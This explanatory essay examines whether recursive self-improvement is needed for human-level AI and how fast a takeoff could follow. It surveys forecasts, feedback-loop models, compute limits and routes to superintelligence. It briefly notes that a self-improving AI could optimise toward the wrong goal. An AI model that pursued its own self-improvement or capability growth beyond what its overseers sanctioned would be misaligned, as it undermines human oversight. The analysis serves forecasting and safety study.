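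In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the RAND Corporation. They found that AI had automated significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. That finding leaves out undisclosed systems, and Anthropic's redactions show that not everything is disclosed. The researchers also found that the leading companies don't report systematically on how much of their progress comes from AI-generated ideas.

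By most accounts, weak recursion was under way before anyone had built human-level AGI. So if AGI arrives in the next few years, weak recursion will have come first, but that won't show it was necessary. Similarly, designers have used older chips to make every new chip since the 1970s, but nobody knows what they could have done without them.

### Which comes first, automated research or AGI?

Strong recursion raises a question of order. Will AI take over AI research before it can do most other intellectual work, or afterwards?

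The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, expects AI to automate AI research before it matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025, a company has an AI better than any human programmer by March 2027 and one better than any human AI researcher by that August. AI that outperforms people at everything follows within months. In a model the group published in December 2025, AI also automates coding for AI research first, then AI research as a whole, and then matches the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

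The argument is that AI research may be unusually easy to automate because companies have a strong reason to train AI for it, it's easy to check whether code runs, and the companies already own the computers needed for the experiments. The automated researchers can then work on whatever AI still does badly. This is the closest idea in recent forecasting to the old plan for a seed AI, which would be good at programming early on, though here the AI mostly trains new networks instead of rewriting itself.

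Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett took the opposite view in "Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D", a March 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. They argued that research is less of a pure thinking job than it looks, because researchers also coordinate with colleagues, keep track of projects that last for months, use equipment, and decide which results to believe. An AI that could do all of this could also do a large share of the other jobs in the economy, many of which are easier. Ideas also need testing, and thinking can't replace the computers that experiments require. On this view, AI transforms ordinary work first, and full automation of research comes late.

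The central dispute is whether AI research is a narrow skill or a broad one. Evidence from 2026 so far partly supports both positions. AI does a far larger share of the coding at AI companies than of the work in most other jobs, as Kokotajlo's group expected. But progress in coding hasn't yet extended to the rest of the job, including choosing what to study, which Erdil and Barnett would expect to be hard to automate. Kokotajlo thinks the remaining gap will close quickly. Mother Jones quotes him as saying, after METR's report, that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all".

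If his order proves right, it would show only that a group of well-funded companies reached automated research before AGI, not that AGI depends on it. If Erdil and Barnett are right, an AI with human-level ability across most work would exist before AI could do AI research alone, which would show that strong recursion isn't necessary.

### The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and claims that it was AGI followed within days. The business newspaper Expansión ran an article headlined "AGI has arrived", which also reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed the claim.

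Much of the excitement was over ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave Astra 62.7% when it used the same supporting software as other models, and 99.9% with software that included features OpenAI had designed to manage what stays in the model's context. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The puzzles also test only some human abilities, and long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 had scored zero, is not among them.

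If the claim were true, AGI would have arrived before strong recursion, roughly as Erdil and Barnett predicted. People and AI tools built Astra together, and no disclosed system was designing its own successors when Sarma and colleagues surveyed the field a month later. If Astra also keeps the same design while it works, a machine would have reached human level without redesigning itself. We still wouldn't know whether AI help is necessary in practice, because OpenAI's researchers had plenty of it.

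### When help becomes a necessity

Suppose human researchers, working at a steady pace without AI, would need ten more years to reach AGI. If AI doubles their pace, they will need five. Saving five years may matter enormously, but AI is only an accelerator in this case, because people would have reached AGI without it.

Now suppose discoveries get harder to make, and each year of human-only research brings 80% as much progress as the year before. If the first year's progress counts as 1, the total is

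1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

Total progress approaches five years' worth at today's pace, however long people keep working. If AGI requires ten years' worth, people will never reach it on their own. They would need something else, most obviously help from AI.

| Distance to AGI, in years of progress at today's human-only pace | Time needed if progress stays steady | Time needed if each year brings 80% of the last |
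|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 years | about 7 years |
| 4.9 | 4.9 years | about 17½ years |
| 10 | 10 years | never |

So the answer depends on how far away AGI is and how quickly human progress would fade, and both are unknown. The middle row shows how sensitive the answer is to both. After ten years, a researcher in that scenario would have almost reached AGI but might easily conclude that people could get no further.

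A constant doubling wouldn't get the researchers in the last row to AGI, however. If AI doubles each year's progress, the series becomes 2 + 1.6 + 1.28 + …, which approaches ten but never reaches it. And if progress fades because people have already made the easier discoveries, working twice as fast only uses up the remaining ones sooner, and the limit stays at five. AI's help has to grow, or the AI has to find things that people would never have found. If the help became 25% more effective every year, it would exactly cancel the decline (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and AGI would take ten years. So where AI is necessary, it has to keep getting better at research, and a fixed tool such as a compiler wouldn't be enough.

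A third possibility is that human-only research would progress steadily but take 200 years to reach AGI. People could get there without AI in principle, but no company's investors would wait that long. AI would be necessary in practice because it saves so much time.

### Is human research running out?

The record before October 2025 doesn't show an annual decline close to 20%. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline because Anthropic's progress was fairly regular then and AI wasn't yet doing much of the work. METR added that progress may have been unusually slow in the years before the acceleration, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

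Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. Companies kept progress regular by hiring more people and buying more computers every year. With the same staff and computers, progress would have slowed.

Computer chips show the same thing over a much longer period. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7% a year over some four decades. If the industry had kept the same number of researchers, each year would have brought about 93% as much progress as the one before, and by the formula above the total could never have exceeded about 15 years' worth. But the industry hired more researchers,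 and chips kept improving at nearly the old rate for decades.

The world can't keep adding researchers and computers at the recent pace forever, so progress by human researchers alone would presumably slow eventually. For example, an AI company that tripled its annual spending on computers every year for five years could go from $100 million to $24.3 billion, but not from $100 billion to $24.3 trillion. AI would be needed to do the research only if this slowdown came before human researchers reached AGI.

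Cotra's calculation suggests how much AI already contributes to AI progress. That progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods, which achieve more with the same computing power.

1. Suppose better methods normally account for half of all progress and growth in training compute for the other half. If the compute half stays as it was, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If methods account for two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for other uncertainties, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
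2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work increases, output rises with its square root. The researchers then need to do as much as if they worked four to nine times as fast.
3. After a year at the doubled pace, they have used up easy discoveries sooner than usual, so they need still more help to keep it up. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

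Cotra stresses how uncertain her estimate is. It is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but those reports are weak evidence. Her calculation can't confirm that gain, because it starts from METR's estimate and will be too high if METR's is.

Cotra's third step matters most for the question of necessity. To sustain the doubled pace, AI's contribution has to keep growing, while the human workforce grows about as fast as before. Cotra also doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring more people, however many it hired. Ten people working for one day are not equivalent to one person working for ten days. So AI is probably necessary for progress at the *current* speed, but that makes it necessary for AGI only if AGI has to be reached by a certain date.

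The help AI gave up to October 2026 also looks more like acceleration. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff had found some promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. Without Claude, they could have tried the same ideas more slowly, though they might have given up before reaching the good one. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method is a better candidate for something people wouldn't have found, because Strassen's 49 had stood for that case since 1969. But few people were looking for a better one by 2025, and the method didn't bring AGI noticeably closer.

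There would be stronger evidence that AGI requires recursive self-improvement if AI solved a problem that had blocked AGI despite years of hard work by researchers, and solved it in a way people couldn't have. Continual learning might be such a problem, although people have already proposed several approaches to it. The clearest refutation would be a human-level AI built by people who did the research themselves. That now seems unlikely, because no leading company has a reason to do the research without AI.

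## What each answer implies for takeoff

Even if someone proved that people could never have reached human-level AGI without AI's help, we still wouldn't know how quickly AI would move beyond human level. That depends on whether human-level AI is good enough at AI research to start and sustain recursive self-improvement. Many writers merge this with the question of whether recursive self-improvement is needed to reach human level, but a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to the other.

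"Enough" here means that if AI systems of about human ability worked on AI research, their gains would sustain further gains without an ever-growing supply of people and computers. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't show this, because it starts with a machine far above human level.

### Four combinations

| Is RSI needed to reach human level? | Is human level enough to start RSI? | Warning signs before human level | Time from human-level to far superhuman AI |
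|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | AI research speeds up while AI is still worse than people at most things | Probably short, perhaps months, because the loop is already running |
| Yes | No | The same early speed-up, but it fades near human level | Long, unless people find another way forward |
| No | Yes | Perhaps none in the pace of research; the speed-up may begin only after AI matches people | Months to several years, depending on how much each gain helps the next |
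| No | No | Steady progress that follows spending on staff and computers | Probably years or decades, though a new design could make it much shorter |

Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI fits the top row, although he never said self-improvement was the only way to reach human level. Hall's view fits the bottom row, at least for the first human-level machines, which he expected to be secretaries and truck drivers.

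"Yes" can be followed by "no" without contradiction. If recursive self-improvement brings AI to human level, it must be running when AI gets there, but it could then stall. For example, AI systems might improve one another by getting better at learning from what people have written, then stop improving because they can't form new concepts of their own. Genewein and colleagues call this possible obstacle the abstraction barrier.

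The combination of "no" and "yes" would be the hardest to prepare for, since anyone waiting for research to speed up might see nothing unusual until AI had already reached human level. The speed-up that METR measured in 2026 makes that combination less likely, but we still can't tell which row we are in, because AI can speed up research without being necessary for it and a speed-up can fade.

### Chalmers on methods that people can extend

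In *The Singularity* (2010), the Australian philosopher David Chalmers asked whether methods that produce human-level intelligence are "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve them to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but he pointed out that better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, which would copy the structure of a brain into a computer, isn't obviously extendible either. A more accurate emulation would only match the original person more closely, though a faster computer could make it think faster.

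His argument has three steps, which *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, a reference entry, also outlines:

1. If people create human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
2. They will be able to extend that method soon afterwards.
3. Extending it will produce AI above human level.

In this case people extend the method, so AI could pass human level without any recursive self-improvement. Chalmers thought machine learning would probably qualify as an extendible method, because its users could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. In an earlier talk, reported by The New Atlantis, he had considered simulated evolution the most plausible route to AI and doubted that people could design it directly.

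To get from slightly above human level to far above it, Chalmers also assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. If each system designs one that is 10% more capable, the 25th generation will be almost 11 times as capable as the original. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability will never rise more than about 21% above the original level.

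The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected that being intelligent at a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, considered this probably the strongest of Walsh's six arguments against an intelligence explosion. He also quoted his own earlier doubt about whether human-level intelligence is enough for self-improvement. People can read their own DNA, a kind of source code, but don't understand how it produces their intelligence. An AI would have an easier task in one respect, because its builders could give it their programs, notes and test results.

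Yampolskiy replied to Walsh that diminishing returns don't have to impose a ceiling. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, even though each term is smaller than the last. That is correct, but the sum needs more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, so a process like this could go on forever without ever looking like an explosion.

### Bostrom's crossover

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described the speed of improvement with a simple ratio:

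rate of improvement = effort put into improving the system ÷ difficulty of improving it

At first, people do nearly all the work of improving an AI system. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point where the system starts to do most of that work itself. After that, a more capable system contributes more to its own improvement, so progress accelerates unless further improvement gets harder as fast.

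The crossover doesn't have to happen when AI reaches human level. Suppose 2,000 people are improving an AI system, and one copy of the system does as much useful research as one person. A single copy would make almost no difference, while 2,000 copies would do half the work. An AI that was very good at AI research but poor at everything else could also reach the crossover long before it counted as AGI.

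A company might be able to run far more than 2,000 copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how many researchers OpenAI's computers could replace. (The paper's many contributors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.) OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI models produce around 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than 2026 models, and it doesn't account for whether 20 million researchers could find enough useful work.

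*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also separates the start of self-amplifying improvement from any particular level of intelligence. In its model, improvement becomes self-amplifying when a gain in AI's research ability speeds up later research more than the growing difficulty of progress slows it down. Depending on how hard research is, this could happen below human level, well above it or never.

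Bostrom also described ways for AI to improve quickly without redesigning itself. A system that had just learned to read with real understanding could quickly read a large library. Or researchers might have every part of a general intelligence except one, and finding the missing part could take the AI from below human level to far above it. Either way, takeoff could be fast even if the AI never did any AI research.

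### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the human record

François Chollet, then a Google engineer, argued in November 2017 that an intelligence explosion was implausible. One of his arguments was that billions of human brains have existed, and no individual brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself. If human-level intelligence were enough to start an explosion, he thought, we should have seen some sign of it.

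Chollet's other main argument was that science and civilisation already improve themselves, because each generation uses what the last one discovered. He thought their progress had still been roughly linear, since later discoveries take much more work. He accepted that civilisation as a whole might create superhuman AI, but he expected this to happen gradually, which puts him in or near the bottom row of the table.

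Yudkowsky replied the following month. He thought comparing individual people was misleading because all human brains are so similar, and he preferred to compare people with chimpanzees. Somebody who had seen only chimpanzees could have argued that an animal's surroundings would prevent a better brain from achieving much more, and humans would have proved them wrong. He also held that human history, in which knowledge grew while brains stayed the same, can't show what would happen if the minds doing the research improved as well.

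This reply weakens Chollet's evidence, but it doesn't show that an explosion would occur. Human-level AI might also resemble a civilisation more than a single brain, because it could run as millions of copies. That would shift the relevant evidence from the failure of individual brains towards the record of science. Hanson's view that human ability comes largely from culture supports the same shift.

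Whether the record of science is linear depends partly on the measure. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, note that growth can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, that number grows exponentially, while the number of doublings grows linearly. Which scale matters for takeoff depends on how much more an AI can do after each doubling, and no one has a good general answer to that.

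### Christiano: mediocre self-improvers come first

In February 2018 Paul Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it. The mediocre one will already speed up research a little, and people will use it. By the time the excellent one arrives, the world will have changed a great deal, and the new system will be only somewhat better than its predecessor.

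Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3%, which is closer to the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. So even in his "slow" takeoff, world output would grow faster than it ever has. Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and would have called Christiano's version moderate.

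If Christiano is right, self-improvement and general ability will increase together, and the yes-or-no answers in the table become matters of degree. AI might supply a tenth of the progress when it is well below human level and nine-tenths when it is slightly above. There would be many warning signs. He would have expected the gradual speed-up in AI research by 2026, although the world economy had not sped up comparably.

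But a gradual increase in ability can still lead to a sudden increase in speed. Suppose AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (share that people still do)

If AI did its share of the work instantly, research would go twice as fast when AI did half the work, 10 times as fast at 90%, and 100 times as fast at 99%. The last few tasks that people hand over would therefore speed up research more than all the earlier ones. The actual speedup would be smaller because AI takes time and experiments need computers. The change would look more abrupt if AI mastered those last tasks at about the same time than if it mastered them one by one over several years.

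### Byrnes: a fast takeoff with little self-improvement

In June 2025 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how an AI might learn the way the brain does, argued that takeoff would be very fast and would hardly involve recursive self-improvement. He doubts that language models will become AGI and expects it to come from a different design, perhaps one that a small group discovers and can run on modest computers.

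Language models were useful long before they were generally intelligent, because they learned to imitate people. A system that doesn't imitate people has to work things out for itself. Byrnes thinks such a system will seem irrelevant until it can do this well, and by then it will have most of what it needs to go far beyond people. He guessed that getting from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, so ten people could do it in three years or less.

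Byrnes would say that recursive self-improvement isn't needed, and his takeoff forecast hardly depends on whether human level is enough to start it. He expects few warning signs, because a weak version of the new AI design would attract little money or attention. AlphaZero is a limited precedent. It wasn't useful to anyone while it played badly, and it became superhuman within hours.

Christiano's argument suggests the reply that people usually find a mediocre version of an important technology and improve it over years. Byrnes can agree that mediocre versions will exist but deny that they will be good enough to change the economy. They disagree largely about whether language models, or something much like them, will be the first AGI. If so, Byrnes's argument doesn't apply to the arrival of AGI, although a later design could still produce a second, sharper jump.

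### A model of the feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns once AI has automated AI research. The usual model, a version of which Chan and colleagues set out, keeps the supply of computers fixed and follows only the software:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × E^λ

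Here S is the level of software, dS/dt is how fast it is improving, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.7, for example, doubling the effort makes software improve only 1.6 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find as S grows. With β = 1 and constant effort, each doubling of S takes twice as long as the one before.

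While people do the research, E depends on how many of them a company can hire. After full automation, better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or better ones, so the model makes E proportional to S. Substituting this gives

dS/dt = a × S^(1+λ−β)

where *a* is a constant. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, a × S^(λ−β). This rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

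r = λ/β > 1

(This is not the *r* in the earlier model of a seed AI, though 1 was the dividing line there too.)

Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Suppose that β = 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| λ (equal to r when β = 1) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | about 3½ months | 5.8 years |
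| 1.0 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 6½ years | 30 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good, by whatever measure defines S. All three rows assume that AI has completely automated the research, but progress accelerates only in the top row. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against Good's argument.

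With λ = 1.2, the formula also predicts infinitely many doublings within about eight years, which is physically impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits, so the formula can describe only part of a takeoff.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues report estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the dividing line of 1. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last is entirely above 1.

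Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent gains in training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. This assumes full automation, a constant r and no other bottlenecks.

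These estimates of r could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which misses useful work in neighbouring areas. Computing power also grew quickly throughout the period, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

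Making E proportional to S is also a problem. If software needs less compute to run, the same computers can run more copies, and the link is clear. If it instead needs less compute to *train*, a company can train a more capable AI, but it isn't obvious how many extra researchers that is worth. A thousand average physicists might not replace one Einstein, in which case gains in capability would count for more than they do in the model.

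The size of a takeoff depends on more than the value of r. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also includes the initial speed-up from automation, the diminishing returns from adding researchers who work in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software. If software is already close to those limits, a high r would produce a short burst and then a plateau.

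Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the feedback was already strong enough in 2026, before full automation. They measure AI's ability with a combined test score from Epoch AI.

1. Historically, research effort and the efficiency of AI software both roughly tripled each year. On this evidence, a given percentage increase in effort brings about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
2. When efficiency improves by a factor of 2.7, the score goes up by about 6.5 points.
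3. To keep the loop going, those 6.5 points must in turn raise research effort by a factor of 2.7. That takes roughly 15% more effort for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude's score rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and a staff survey between the two releases suggested that AI had made engineers four times as productive. That fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, and they think the staff probably overestimated it. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They conclude that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback was getting stronger and might cross the threshold soon.

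### Limited computing power

The main objection to a software explosion is that testing ideas takes computing power. Twenty million AI researchers may have only the same computers as the 2,000 people they replaced, and they would need those computers both to run themselves and to run experiments. If testing an idea requires training a model about 1% the size of the final one, then making the final training run 100 times larger also makes every test 100 times larger. Chan and colleagues say the limited data imply that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

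It isn't clear that improvements to AI have to be tested in large experiments. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so. But some improvements hardly show up in small experiments. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better software is useful only up to the amount of computing power available:

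capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 or a million then adds nothing until someone buys more computers. They don't claim the world is like this, and people may have found mainly large-scale improvements because that is where they looked. But past data come from years in which T kept growing, so they can't easily tell us what would happen if it stopped.

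AI may also be good at only part of the work. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, half for a process that AI can make more efficient and half for one that it can't. If AI makes the first process ten times cheaper, the total falls to $55 million. Making it a hundred times cheaper reduces the total only to $50.5 million. Progress would be fast for a while and then nearly stop, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Someone watching the first few months could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

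Training time also limits how fast takeoff can be. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more. If every generation of AI needed a new run, there could be at most four generations a year, however clever the researchers were. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving a model after its initial training, and more efficient methods may shorten the runs, but nobody knows how much time either could save.

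If these limits are severe, human-level AI won't be enough to start a software explosion, even with millions of copies. AI could still speed up progress by earning money that pays for more chips, or by designing better ones. Factories and power stations take years to build, so this would probably be slower than a software explosion.

### Four routes beyond human level

AI could also become far more capable than people without improving itself. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, by which they mean AI more capable than large organisations of people, and only one of those routes is recursive improvement.

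| Route | What takes AI beyond human level | Does AI have to help improve AI? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power and data, larger models, and more or faster copies | No | How much extra ability the extra scale brings |
| New methods | A different architecture or way of training | No, people could find it | When anyone will find it, and what new problems it brings |
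| Groups of AI systems | Many AGIs that divide up work, as people do in a company or market | No | How well very large groups would work together |
| Recursive improvement | AI produces better code, data or ways of working, which lead to better AI | Yes | Whether the gains accelerate or fade |

Scaling alone could make a large difference within a few years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware performance for the price grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Multiplied together, these factors increase usable computing power about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, a developer who can run one copy of an AI today could run ten billion.

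Some expect the cost of running a given AI to fall at least fourfold a year, even if spending stopped growing. At that rate, if the first human-level AGI cost $1,000 an hour to run, it would cost about 24 cents an hour six years later. People could achieve this with ordinary engineering, although sustaining the gains might take more and more researchers.

An AI that thinks faster or costs less to run isn't necessarily more capable. Walsh's example, which Everitt and colleagues repeat, is that a dog would never beat a decent chess player, however fast it thought. This is a good reason to doubt that speed alone could take a weak AI to human level. It is less convincing for an AI already at human level, because people solve harder problems when they have more time and more colleagues. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running far faster than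 a person, would together amount to superintelligence.

Those systems would have to cooperate, and human organisations often lose much of their advantage to meetings and misunderstandings. AI systems could exchange information much faster. An AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, so a company would need fewer layers of management. But copies of one model may make the same mistakes, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether near-identical systems would gain as much from working together as people with different skills do.

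The routes can also reinforce one another. More computing power allows more AI researchers, who may find a new method that makes better use of the computers. This makes it hard to say, even afterward, how much of a takeoff is due to recursive improvement.

An AI that improves AI needs some way to tell whether each change has helped, and this gets harder once the systems are better than the people who test them. For example, no rule decides which of two superhuman systems gives better legal advice, so a self-improving AI could spend years getting better at the wrong thing. Making cheaper copies of an existing AGI would largely avoid this problem.
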